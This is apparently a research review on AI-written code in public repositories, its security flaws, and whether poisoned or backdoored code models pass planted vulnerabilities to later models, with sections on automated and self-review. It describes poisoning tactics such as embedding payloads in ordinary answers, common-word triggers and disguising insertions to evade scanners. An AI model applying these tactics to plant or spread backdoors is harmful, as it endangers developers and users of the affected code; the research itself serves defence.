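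The researchers then ran the classifier on 31 million functions from public GitHub projects. By December 2024, it attributed 30.1% of new or heavily changed functions by US developers to AI, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. Coding agents were not yet common, so much of that code probably came from chatbots and completion tools, which rarely leave a marker. The classifier found almost no AI code in 2020, which suggests that it seldom mislabels human code as AI code.

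The detector in *AI Code in the Wild* is much less reliable. It combines five existing tools for spotting AI-written text. If the most precise tool is over 90% confident that a file is AI-written, the detector labels it AI-written. Otherwise, it uses a weighted average of all five. In a test on equal numbers of human-written and AI-written files, it was right 71.8% of the time.

Its errors have a large effect on estimates of volume. Let s be the true share of AI-written files, h the share of those files that the detector catches, and f the share of human files that it wrongly labels as AI. The share it reports is then

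q = s·h + (1 − s)·f.

The test results give h = 72.2% and imply that f is about 28.6%. The detector would therefore report about 28.6% AI-written code even if people had written everything. It reported 25.4% for Java files in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories, which is lower. It also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only late that year. These figures are too weak to estimate how much public code AI writes.

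### Which mistakes AI code repeats

*AI Code in the Wild* is more useful for comparing kinds of flaw, because it used the same detector for all of them. Among files linked to published vulnerabilities, the detector attributed to AI 50.7% of those with badly escaped output and 43.1% of those with weak cryptography, but less than a quarter overall. The comparison could still be misleading if the detector is less accurate on some kinds of code, such as short cryptographic functions.

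The kinds of flaw with the highest AI shares mostly involved unchecked input, poor encoding or risky library functions, and only 9.6% involved access control. Broken access control was the most common problem in Deng and colleagues' audit of vibe-coded applications. Those agents built whole applications and had to decide who could see what, while AI tools in established projects more often fill in part of an existing design.

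The flaws attributed to AI were about as severe as human ones, with a median severity score of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.1. But attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether AI makes security better or worse overall. Its breakdown by programming language shows AI introducing more vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, while its timeline shows AI fixing more than it introduces for most of the period.

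### Why one exploit could reach many projects

The abstract of *AI Code in the Wild* also reports that "near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects", but the paper gives no count of them. The claim is plausible because a model tends to answer similar requests in similar ways. Two programmers who ask the same model for a login page are more likely to end up with the same mistake than two who each write their own.

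Using different models may not reduce these flaws much, since their developers train them on overlapping public code. In Veracode's tests, models from many companies failed the log injection tasks about 87% of the time.

Shared mistakes make attacks cheaper. If an attacker spends F hours developing an exploit that works on m projects, and c hours using it on each one, the average cost per victim is

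F/m + c.

Suppose an exploit takes 40 hours to develop. If 400 projects have the flaw in nearly the same form, the attacker spends an average of six minutes of development time per victim, compared with 40 hours if only one project had it.

People share mistakes too, by copying from the same tutorials or using the same library. But when a library has a flaw, its maintainers can release one fix, and automated tools can warn every project that uses the old version. When a model has written the same flaw separately in 400 projects, each project's maintainers have to find and repair their own copy.

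How far this has gone is uncertain. Claude Code accounted for 16.9 of the 17.8 percentage points in Amplifying's November sample, which suggests heavy dependence on one company's models. But those models differ from version to version, and the count omits tools that leave no marker. A planted vulnerability could be more uniform than these accidental flaws, because the attacker chooses what the model writes.

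### Is it worse than human code?

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI code with human code from the same projects. They searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited a tool such as ChatGPT with writing the code. For each piece of AI code, they looked for human code from before the project's first known use of AI, in the same language, of similar size and preferably from a nearby folder. They matched 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files.

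| Measure | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| All CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.520 |
| Duplication across files | 13.22% | 26.62% |
| Time until another developer changed the code | 28.28 days | 11.23 days |

The AI code had fewer alerts overall, but unused or ineffective code caused about half of the human code's alerts and 44.6% of the AI code's. Without those alerts, the gap would narrow from 3.5 alerts per 1,000 lines to about 1.1. The AI code had more high-risk alerts than the human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but fewer in C++, Java and Python.

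Maintenance results were less favourable to AI. The first week showed little difference, but over 30 and 90 days developers changed the AI code more often, and follow-up fixes were slightly more common. It also took longer for a second developer to touch the AI code. A planted flaw could therefore go unnoticed for longer, because that developer might have been the first person other than the author to read the code closely.

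This is fairly good evidence that AI code which people chose to keep is about as secure as code they wrote themselves. It is weaker evidence about agents that commit unread code, because most of the comments credited ChatGPT, and many of these programmers had probably pasted the code in themselves and at least looked at it. People who openly credit an AI tool may also be more careful than those who don't.

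An older study that did not compare against human-written code also found no detectable flaws in most code credited to AI. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used CodeQL to scan 7,703 files collected in February 2024 and found no security weakness in 87.9% of them. CodeQL flagged 16% to 19% of the Python files but at most about 7% of the TypeScript files.

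### How long the problems last

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed AI-written code after it entered a project. They found 302,579 commits with AI markers in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars each, and scanned the affected files before and after each commit. They counted a problem as AI-introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

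The scans found 484,366 such problems. Most were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. Security problems made up 4.7% of the total and appeared in 1.7% of the commits. Two patterns, unsafe file paths and unsafe text formatting, accounted for 59% of the security problems, which is consistent with AI tools repeating a few mistakes.

Liu and colleagues found that commits with AI markers introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. People adding new code might do the same. The study had no human comparison because the researchers couldn't be sure that unmarked commits were free of AI help.

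Overall, 22.7% of the tracked problems were still in the latest version of their projects. The figure was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. Developers seem to fix most problems fairly soon and leave the rest, although the older problems came from a different mix of projects and tools. In one case, Copilot added code vulnerable to SQL injection to Microsoft's data-formulator, and a maintainer removed it several weeks later.

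Commits by Claude averaged 0.103 security problems each. At that rate, the 2.6 million Claude Code commits in one week of March 2026 would have added roughly 270,000 problems. The true number is probably lower, because many commits don't touch program code and about one in seven of the problems that Liu and colleagues checked by hand was a false alarm. Many of the real problems would not be exploitable.

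### Which of this code could end up in training data

A model developer who collects only popular repositories would miss most of those that contain AI-written code. Liu and colleagues found possible AI commits in 587,118 repositories, but only 12,770 of these, about 2%, had at least 100 stars. A lower threshold would let in much more AI-written code. Robbes and colleagues found agent traces in 72% to 76% of new projects, all of which had at least 10 stars. Almost any selection would include the repositories behind widely used packages, where about one commit in 20 now has a marker of AI use.

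Removing AI-written code would be difficult. The markers of AI authorship are usually in a project's history, so a developer who collects only the files loses them. *Amplifying* notes that they can also disappear when a project combines several commits into one. A detector like the one in *AI Code in the Wild* would discard about 29% of the human files and keep about 28% of the AI ones. Daniotti and colleagues' classifier looks more accurate but works only on Python functions. Removing duplicate files would catch exact copies, but a five-line insecure template inside otherwise different files would probably get through.

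A model developer may also want to keep AI-written code in its training data, since code that works and that a project has accepted can be useful for training regardless of who or what wrote it. The companies behind the leading models disclose little about which public code they collect or how they filter it. No published figure seems to exist for the share of AI-written code in any of their recent training sets.

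## Do planted vulnerabilities grow as models train on model-written code?

A planted behaviour can pass from one model to another through the first model's output, but no published experiment seems to have followed a planted vulnerability through several generations of code models. Most ordinary attacks fade as they pass between models because few everyday requests trigger them. Flaws that need no rare trigger are more likely to persist. In the closest test on code, two planted insecure behaviours became more common when a second model learned from the first.

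### Persistence, spread and amplification

A planted flaw persists if later models still write it. This can happen even without training on model-written code, since a developer who reuses an old dataset trains the next model on the attacker's original files. The flaw spreads if it reaches models, projects or tasks that the attacker never touched, for example when an agent commits a weak cipher mode to a public repository and another company collects that code for training. It grows if its share of the relevant code rises from one generation of models to the next without further work by the attacker.

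A flaw can appear in more projects even as the share of projects containing it falls. If 1,000 projects contain it this year and 2,000 do next year, but the total number of projects grows fourfold, the number of vulnerable projects doubles while their share halves. An attacker looking for victims cares about the number, but the next model's behaviour depends mostly on the share, although the number matters too.

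### A simple model of the loop

Let x be the flawed share of the relevant training code, such as all the code that encrypts messages. A rough formula for the next generation is

next x = (1 − a)h + a·s·k·x.

Here a is the share of that code written by models, and h is the flaw rate in the rest, including flaws an attacker plants there. The factor s is the fraction of flawed model-written code that survives review and filtering. The factor k is the rate at which a model writes the flaw divided by the flaw's rate in its training code. If 1% of the training code has the flaw and the model writes it 2% of the time, k is 2.

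Suppose h is zero, so that new flaws come only from models. Each generation then multiplies x by a·s·k, and after n generations

x_n = (a·s·k)ⁿ · x_0.

The flaw fades if a·s·k is below 1, stays level at exactly 1, and sustains itself and grows only above 1. If h is not zero and a·s·k is below 1, x settles where one generation equals the next:

x = (1 − a)h / (1 − a·s·k).

The table uses invented values. Models write 30% of the code (a = 0.3), the flaw rate in the rest is 1% (h = 1%), and review removes nothing (s = 1). In the last column, an attacker plants the flaw once and h then returns to zero.

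| Generation | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | One-time plant, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.30% | 1.90% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.59% | 4.28% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 1.69% | 7.70% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.75% | 24.36% | 0.006% |

With k = 1, the loop doesn't change the share. With k = 2, the share settles at 1.75%, so feedback makes an existing problem worse, but only up to a limit. With k = 4, a·s·k is 1.2 and the share keeps growing. By generation 11, the formula would have the model writing the flaw in about 120% of its relevant code, which is impossible. In reality, k has to fall as a flaw becomes common. If the model wrote the flaw every time, the share would level off at 30.7%, because people would still be writing the other 70% of the code.

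The one-time plant fades even though the model doubles it each time, because models write only 30% of the next training set. This assumes each generation trains on fresh code. If the attacker's files stay in the dataset, h never returns to zero and the flaw persists at a low level.

With no filtering, a flaw can sustain itself only if k exceeds 1/a. If models write 30% of the relevant code, which is the style-based estimate for Python functions by US developers in late 2024, k must exceed 3.3. The threshold is 20 at 5% and 1.33 at 75%. A developer who deliberately trains on another model's answers can push a close to 1, so the loop is more dangerous in that case than in public code.

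### How strongly models reproduce a flaw

A model that always picks the most probable output can amplify a pattern in its training data. If 60% of its training examples use ECB, it writes ECB every time, and k is about 1.7. If 40% use ECB, it never writes ECB, and k is zero. Real models usually add some randomness, which moves k back towards 1. On this reasoning, a flaw that most training examples share would tend to become more common, and a rare one would tend to disappear.

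The nearest measurement for code comes from *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), which studied distillation, or training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The researchers fine-tuned a Gemma teacher with 9 billion parameters on 5,000 Python examples, some of them poisoned, and then trained a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters on the teacher's answers to 2,500 other tasks. The poisoned examples were meant to instill two habits that needed no trigger phrase. The model would choose a weak starting value for the random number generator when writing code that creates passwords, and it would import a plausible but unverified library.

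| Planted habit | Teacher | Student | Student ÷ teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak starting value for passwords | 75.8% | 88.5% | 1.17 |
| Unverified library | 58.0% | 77.0% | 1.33 |

Models that Chaudhari and colleagues had not poisoned never showed either habit. The last column is a fair estimate of k if the teacher behaved the same way on the student's training tasks as it did in the tests. The student trained only on the teacher's answers, with no filter, so a and s were both 1 and the habits grew. If only 30% of the training code came from such a teacher, a·s·k would be 0.35 to 0.40, and both habits would fade.

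The password flaw is also harder to exploit than intended. Chaudhari and colleagues say it leaves 1,000 possible starting values, but the line of code in their paper doesn't round its result to a whole number, so there would be many more. This doesn't affect the comparison, which measures how often each model wrote the line.

Choosing the most likely answer can't fully explain these increases. In the same study, the teacher recommended meat dishes in recipe summaries less than half the time (46.8%), but the student did so 72.4% of the time.

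Their experiments on ordinary text also show a planted behavior spreading to new tasks. The researchers trained a teacher model to advertise an invented brand by including 50 poisoned examples, covering many kinds of task, in its 10,000 training examples. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised the brand in 5.6% of answers and the student in 33.4%.

When the attack targeted a single task instead, 25 poisoned examples were enough to make the teacher advertise in 69.4% of its product review summaries and the student in 76.9%. The teacher's other training tasks did not overlap with the student's, so those 25 were probably the teacher's only examples of that task. This suggests that an attacker can take over a niche task with very few poisoned examples. But the behavior can pass to the next model only if the task comes up in later requests, as it did here because the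 student's training tasks included review summaries.

### The Virus Infection Attack

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens with ordinary requests. In its setup, one developer trains a model on data that an attacker has poisoned. A second developer collects questions from public datasets, has the poisoned model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker controls neither the questions nor the second round of training.

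The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. None of the attacks involved code. Three each planted a claim: that Donald Trump is a bad person, that the mathematical constant e is about 3.14, or that OpenAI is the best technology company. Others used five known kinds of backdoor, in which a trigger made the model answer harmful requests, give negative opinions or refuse to help.

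The main measure was the infection rate, the share of the model's ordinary outputs that contain the payload. One backdoor made the model refuse in 100% of trials with the trigger, but its infection rate was 0.02%.

Liang and colleagues write that infection rates for existing attacks stayed below 0.1%, but their tables show rates of up to 0.45% for the backdoors and 1.10% for one version of the false claim about e. All of these rates are lower than the 2% the attacker put in.

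Poison rarely passes from the first model to the second because people rarely ask about the poisoned topic. In four comparisons of a topic with a public dataset, 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00% of the questions were relevant, and the largest dataset had 3.2 million questions. Liang and colleagues argue that poisoning 40% of the first model's data would not help the attacker, because the second developer would still ask the first model about other things.

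The modified attack gets around this by placing the payload inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, so the model learns to add it whatever the question. The table shows infection rates for the three planted claims. The middle column gives the rates for poisoned question-and-answer pairs, the more conventional attack.

| Planted claim | Ordinary attack | Modified attack, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
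| Donald Trump is bad | 0.20% | 85.64% |
| e is about 3.14 | 0.22% | 62.38% |
| OpenAI is the best company | 0.06% | 87.82% |

For backdoors, the modified attack's infection rates ranged from about 22% to 79%, and most were above 50%.

An ordinary attack whose payload is in 2% of all training examples and 0.2% of outputs has a k of 0.1, while an attack that turns the same 2% into 50% of outputs has a k of 25. With k = 25, a = 0.3 and no filtering, a·s·k would be 7.5, far above the threshold of 1, and a filter would have to remove about 87% of the infected answers to bring it below that. Growth couldn't continue at that pace, because k can't exceed 2 once half the training data contains the payload.

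In an appendix, Liang and colleagues repeated the process for five generations, training each model on the previous one's output. The ordinary attack's success rate dropped sharply after the first generation, while the modified attack's held steady and sometimes rose. This is the most favourable setting for an attacker because all the new training data came from models. The researchers also did not review or filter the answers between generations.

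A reader would notice many of these payloads. One sample answer about African countries has a remark about Trump in the middle. The researchers tried to hide the insertions by having a language model write linking text around them. A scanner that looked for abrupt changes in the text caught 87.2% of payloads inserted at random places but 29.2% of those placed more carefully and disguised. It also wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. But in the main experiments, disguising the payload cut the infection rate from 57.92% to 22.98% for the claim about Trump and from 57.48% to 14.48% for the claim about e.

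The modified attack could also weaken the original backdoor. For the trigger that made the model refuse, the success rate fell from 100% to 58.29%. Mixing ordinary and modified poison restored the success rate to 100%, with an infection rate of 78.72%.

### Why hidden backdoors spread badly

For a behaviour with a trigger, the infection rate is roughly

infection rate = t · r,

where t is the share of ordinary requests that contain the trigger and r is the success rate when they do. Suppose a backdoor succeeds 95% of the time. If its trigger appears in one request in 100,000, the payload appears in about one output in 105,000. If the trigger appears in one request in 100, the payload appears in nearly 1% of outputs, where the developer's own tests are much more likely to find it. The attacker therefore has to trade stealth for spread.

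Distillation experiments mostly support this. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained a student model from each of six backdoored versions of Llama 2, using a popular set of instructions. With the trigger present, every student gave the harmful response in less than 6% of trials, and three gave it no more often than they did without the trigger. One backdoor was triggered by a statement that the year was 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Its success rate fell from 21.0% in the teacher to 5.7% in the student, which gave the same response 3.7% of the time with no trigger. The triggers appeared in at most about 1% of the instructions.

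De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several common words that seldom appear together. The full trigger stayed rare, but each word slightly raised the teacher's probability of the harmful response, and the students learned from those probabilities. The attack's success rate in students reached about 60%.

Public code contains only the text a model wrote, not its probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used triggers made of common words to make teacher models refuse requests, which they did in 99% to 100% of trials. Student models that learned from the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused in 19.0% to 85.5% of trials with the trigger. Students trained only on the teachers' written answers refused in 0% to 3%, hardly more than before training.

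Those students never saw an example of the backdoor at work, and a small number of examples can change the result. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger into 2% of the requests. A student trained on the teacher's written answers gave the harmful response in 56.7% of trials with the trigger. The rate was 89.2% when the student wrote the answers itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word. However, that method needs access to the teacher and doesn't resemble collecting public code.

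With enough poisoned examples, a student model may learn a backdoor even without a poisoned teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained students on 3,000 examples, 150 of which paired a meaningless two-letter trigger with a fixed refusal. Some students never learned from the poisoned teacher and got human-written answers for the other 2,850. When the trigger came at the end of the request, the Llama and Gemma students still learned to refuse in 87% to 93% of trials. The smaller Qwen student did not, but it refused in 62% of trials when the answers came from the teacher. Model-written code that contains both trigger and payload could therefore poison models trained on it, even those from another family.

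A backdoor may change as it passes from teacher to student models. Llama teachers with the trigger at the end of the request also refused about 71% of requests that had a different two-letter string there, but their students refused only 6%. With the trigger at a random position, the rate rose for Gemma, from 14% in the teachers to about 26% in the students. A backdoor that responds to more strings would appear in more ordinary outputs, which would help it spread but also make it easier to detect.

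Sumit and colleagues used a fixed refusal, which is much simpler to produce than a working vulnerability. Hu and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents to teach a model one command reliably, so 150 examples of a complicated code flaw might not be enough.

### What a low infection rate can miss

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found with their gibberish backdoor. An infection rate of 0.1% means five poisoned examples in a training set of 5,000, about the size Liang and colleagues used, but 1,000 in a set of a million. An attack that looks harmless in a small experiment might therefore survive in a large dataset, if the examples contain both the trigger and the payload.

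A model can also pass on a backdoor through text that contains neither the trigger nor the triggered behavior, so the infection rate of such text could be zero. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's writing about unrelated things, and the student partly acquired the teacher's backdoor. It answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. Mansurov and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues had earlier found hidden transfer only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Hidden transfer is therefore more of a concern for a company that trains new models on its own models' output than for unrelated models that share public code.

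### What this suggests for code

Applying these results to public code is an inference, because most of the experiments used text. A backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command, like the one in *Kerkoporta*, would probably not spread through repositories, because the command usually leaves nothing in the committed code. The backdoor could still spread if a developer trained a new agent on records of the compromised agent's sessions, which include its commands.

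A formatting trigger, as in *Poison with Style*, could pass to the next model along with the vulnerability it triggers. If an agent writes a flawed function in a project that uses the Yapf style, the project's formatter keeps that style, and the next model might learn the style and the flaw together. But if someone copies the function into a project with a different style, the flaw remains without the formatting that triggers it.

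A planted flaw should spread most if it has no trigger and affects a common task, such as creating passwords. Every request for that task can produce another copy, and agents that imitate insecure code elsewhere in a project could add more before anyone trains a new model. Such a flaw would also be the easiest to find, since anyone who tests the model on that task will see it. An attacker targeting one company has good reason to prefer a rare trigger, while one who wants as many victims as possible, whoever they are, may accept the higher risk of detection.

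A similar attack has been tested in image generation. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators to hide a faint pattern in every picture of one chosen class, such as aeroplanes. Users who asked for ordinary aeroplane pictures received pictures with the pattern, and classifiers trained on those pictures learned to label images containing it as aeroplanes. With generators trained from scratch on small images, the attack succeeded in roughly 60% to nearly 100% of trials. Fine-tuning an existing generator gave a success rate of only 2.5% in one test, but the rate rose when Lu and colleagues changed the pattern and the training method.

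### A flaw that spread without an attacker

An accidental vulnerability in code for a common task can spread widely. Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, studied a short piece of JavaScript for serving files to web visitors. It doesn't check the requested path, so an attacker can ask for files outside the public folder. The oldest copy they found was in a snippet shared on GitHub in 2010. The code later appeared in a Mozilla community document, Stack Overflow answers and programming courses.

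Several developers warned about the flaw, the first in 2012, but others tested the code and declared it safe. The testers had probably used a web browser, which removes the dangerous part of the address before sending it, but an attacker's program can leave that part in.

The researchers confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaw in 1,756 public projects. They sent full details and a fix to 464 projects, but only 63 repaired it. In the recursion, s was close to 1 for many years, even though people wrote and read the code.

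Language models then reproduced the vulnerability. The researchers asked eight chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and several modes of Microsoft's Copilot, to write such a file server ten times each without outside libraries. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable, and 42 were still vulnerable after the researchers asked the chatbots to make the code secure. In a separate test that asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable.

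Based on these figures, k may be above 1. Among the roughly 42,000 public files that matched the researchers' keywords, a scanner flagged about 20% as vulnerable, whereas the chatbots wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time. The ratio is nearly 5, but this is probably too high, because many of the matching files may not have been file servers and the scanner may have missed some vulnerable ones. The chatbots were also much weaker than current models, which may recognize the flaw.

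Akhoundali and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbots' code went back into public repositories, so the case covers only the part of the loop in which people spread the flaw and models apparently learned it from them. The case does show that a flaw can become common without a trigger, and that an attacker who planted one in a popular tutorial could hope for similar results.

### The experiment nobody has run

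Comparing successive models can't settle the question. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more often than GPT-3.5-turbo, and the Llama 3 models more often than CodeLlama, which was built on Llama 2. But the paper covers only eight models, and their training data and methods also changed between generations. CodeLlama was also a specialised code model, unlike Llama 3.

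Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, showed that repeated training on model-written code can feasibly be studied, using several kinds of automated review. They measured whether the programs worked but did not test whether a planted vulnerability would survive.

A direct test would start with two copies of the same model and plant a flaw in one of them. Both would write code for the same realistic mix of requests, not one chosen to suit the attack. Researchers would then review the code, remove duplicates and filter it by popularity, as a model developer might. They would mix the remaining code from each model with a fixed amount of human code, train a new model on each mix, and repeat the process for at least five generations without adding more poison.

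The clean line of models would show how often the flaw appears by accident. The difference between the two lines would show whether the planted flaw fades, holds steady or grows. Repeating the experiment with different shares of model-written code would estimate k and test whether the threshold matches the formula. One version should use a common task with no trigger, and another should use a rare trigger. A version with each new model from a different family would help rule out hidden transfer between related models.

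Small changes would take many samples to detect. In the example with k = 2, the flawed share of the training code rises from 1% to 1.3% in one generation, so the model's own rate of writing the flaw would rise from 2% to 2.6%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 10,000 relevant outputs from each model, and rarer flaws would take more.

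## Can automated review replace the missing human reviewer?

Automated review can do part of a human reviewer's job, and it may be better than people at catching flaws that match a known pattern. It is weakest when the model that wrote the code also reviews it, because a poisoned model may approve its own malicious code. Using a different model is better, but two models trained on similar public code can miss the same flaws.

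The table shows what each substitute could detect in a program that works normally but contains a planted vulnerability. The last two rows are partly inference, since few experiments have asked models to review code with deliberately planted flaws.

| Reviewer | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Nothing, because the code is valid | Every planted flaw |
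| Tests | Flaws that a hostile test input exposes | Flaws nobody wrote a test for |
| Static analyser | Known bad patterns, such as a call that selects ECB | Disguised patterns and missing permission rules |
| A different model | Familiar flaws, including some that depend on what the program is for | Flaws that are common in both models' training data |
| The model that wrote the code | Some accidental slips | Flaws it was trained to write |

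### What fixed checks can and can't see

Compilers and static analysers don't learn from public code, so an attacker who poisons that code can't change their results. Ghanem considers this their main advantage over a second model. But an analyser detects only the kinds of flaw that someone has written rules for, and it can't determine who should be allowed to see a customer's records. Fuzzers, which run a program on many unusual inputs, find crashes but not leaks that leave the program running normally. Even a mathematical proof shows only that a program meets its written specification, so a program that uses ECB could pass if the specification just says "encrypt the messages".

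How well automated review works depends heavily on the tool. In the *Poison with Style* experiments, CodeShield missed whole classes of flaw that CodeQL could detect. Attackers can also run a public scanner on a payload before planting it, and rewrite it until the scanner finds nothing.

### Models that train on code they have reviewed

Song and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on its own output after different kinds of review. They used four small code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers trained the model on them.

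The researchers compared five options. The first had no filter, the second kept programs that passed Python's compilation check, and the third applied simple rules about length and repetition. The other two used self-review: the model scored 20,000 of its own programs, and the researchers kept the top quarter. One version based the score on how predictable the code was to the model, and the other on how much more likely the model was to label the code "good" than "bad".

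The table shows scores on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, where 1 would mean solving every problem on a single attempt.

| Model | Start | No filter | Compilation | Length and repetition | Self-review, predictability | Self-review, good or bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
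| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Code Llama | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |

Every model scored much worse, whichever filter was used. Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.372 to 0.043 with no filter, to 0.098 with compilation checks and to 0.122 with the good-or-bad self-review. Three of the four models scored highest with that self-review, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that models need outside checks.

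On MBPP+, another set of Python problems, the same self-review did worse than no filter for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.582 to 0.071 with self-review, to 0.082 with no filter, and to 0.127 with compilation checks. Self-review also did little to keep broken programs out of Qwen's training data. In the last round, 32.0% of the programs it kept could run, compared with 33.4% with no filter and 89.8% with the compilation check.

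Small differences in these scores mean little. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the gap between compilation checks and self-review for Qwen is about four problems, and each score comes from a single training run. The researchers also randomly reversed some of the compilation filter's decisions. The model kept 23.0% of its original HumanEval score with no reversals, 4.1% with 5% reversed and 25.7% with 20% reversed. Reversing more decisions shouldn't raise the score, so chance probably has a large effect.

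The experiment measured whether programs gave correct answers, not whether they were secure. The main runs also added no fresh human code, whereas public repositories still receive a lot of it. Replacing 5% of the training programs with fresh, verified ones in an extra test didn't help. The results are good evidence that weak filters can't stop a small model from degrading when it trains on its own output, but they don't show whether a planted vulnerability would survive.

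### Why approving everything equals no review

Song and colleagues treat review as a way of changing the mix of programs in the training data. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c for a given task, and r(c) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The share of accepted programs that are c is then

q(c) = p(c)·r(c) / Σ p(c′)·r(c′),

where the sum covers every program c′ the model might write. If the reviewer accepts everything at the same rate, r(c) is a constant that cancels out, leaving q(c) = p(c). The next model then trains on the same mix as it would with no review. This is obvious for a reviewer that approves everything, but it is equally true of one that rejects half of all programs at random.

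The researchers argue that self-review can drift towards this point because the reviewer changes along with the writer. They report that the good-or-bad scores rose while the programs became less correct. But their filter always kept the top quarter, so it never approved everything. It would have become useless only if its ranking had stopped reflecting quality, and the HumanEval+ results suggest that the ranking was still somewhat informative. The theory describes a way self-review can fail but doesn't predict that it always will.

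The same reasoning applies to a planted flaw. Suppose a fraction x of a model's programs contain the flaw, and the reviewer accepts flawed programs at rate r_f and the others at rate r_o. After review, the flawed share is

x·r_f / (x·r_f + (1 − x)·r_o).

Review reduces the share of flawed programs only if it accepts them at a lower rate (r_f) than other programs (r_o). Testing whether code works can increase that share, since an attacker chooses a flaw that doesn't stop the program from working. If 2% of programs contain the flaw and always pass the tests, while half of the others fail, the flawed share of accepted code rises to 3.9%. Filtering training data for working code could therefore make a planted flaw more likely to become more common from one model to the next.

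### When a model keeps revising its own code

A coding agent often checks its work by revising it, and each revision can add flaws. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with 10 C and Java programs that they had checked for vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row with each of four kinds of prompt, which produced 400 revised programs. No person edited the code between revisions.

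The average number of flaws per program was 2.1 in the earliest revisions, 4.7 in the middle ones and 6.2 in the last three. In one case, the researchers asked the model to improve a secure database function. By the second revision, it had removed the protection against SQL injection.

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct flaws introduced | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
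| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Asking for better security helped, but it still led to new flaws, often because the model misused encryption libraries or added needless layers of protection. Security improved in 27% of these revisions, mostly among the first three, and later revisions often cancelled out the gains. Part of the overall increase in flaws may be due to programs getting longer and more complicated, which was bound to happen with the feature requests in particular.

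*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar problem in a separate experiment with 96 chains of revisions. Security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompt explicitly asked for stronger security. This experiment also used GPT-4o, an old model by current standards, so it doesn't show that newer models have the problem to the same degree.

The problem seems to persist. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, asking GPT-5.6-Terra to review its changes hardly reduced how often known flaws came back, and some flaws in live applications came from agents that had weakened a protection while fixing an error. People make this kind of mistake too. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites a study of 78 vulnerabilities that bug fixes had introduced at Mozilla.

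A model with a backdoor may not remove the planted flaw when it revises the code. The trigger could still be in the context during the review, as a formatting style would be, so the model might write the flaw again. None of these experiments used a poisoned model.

### How AI reviewers do on real pull requests

Open-source projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025.

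AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, though, compared with 25,673 from human reviewers, so projects adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. Among suggestions about defects, projects adopted roughly 5,500 from AI and 330 from humans. These figures exclude comments that describe a problem without supplying replacement code, which is how people often report defects.

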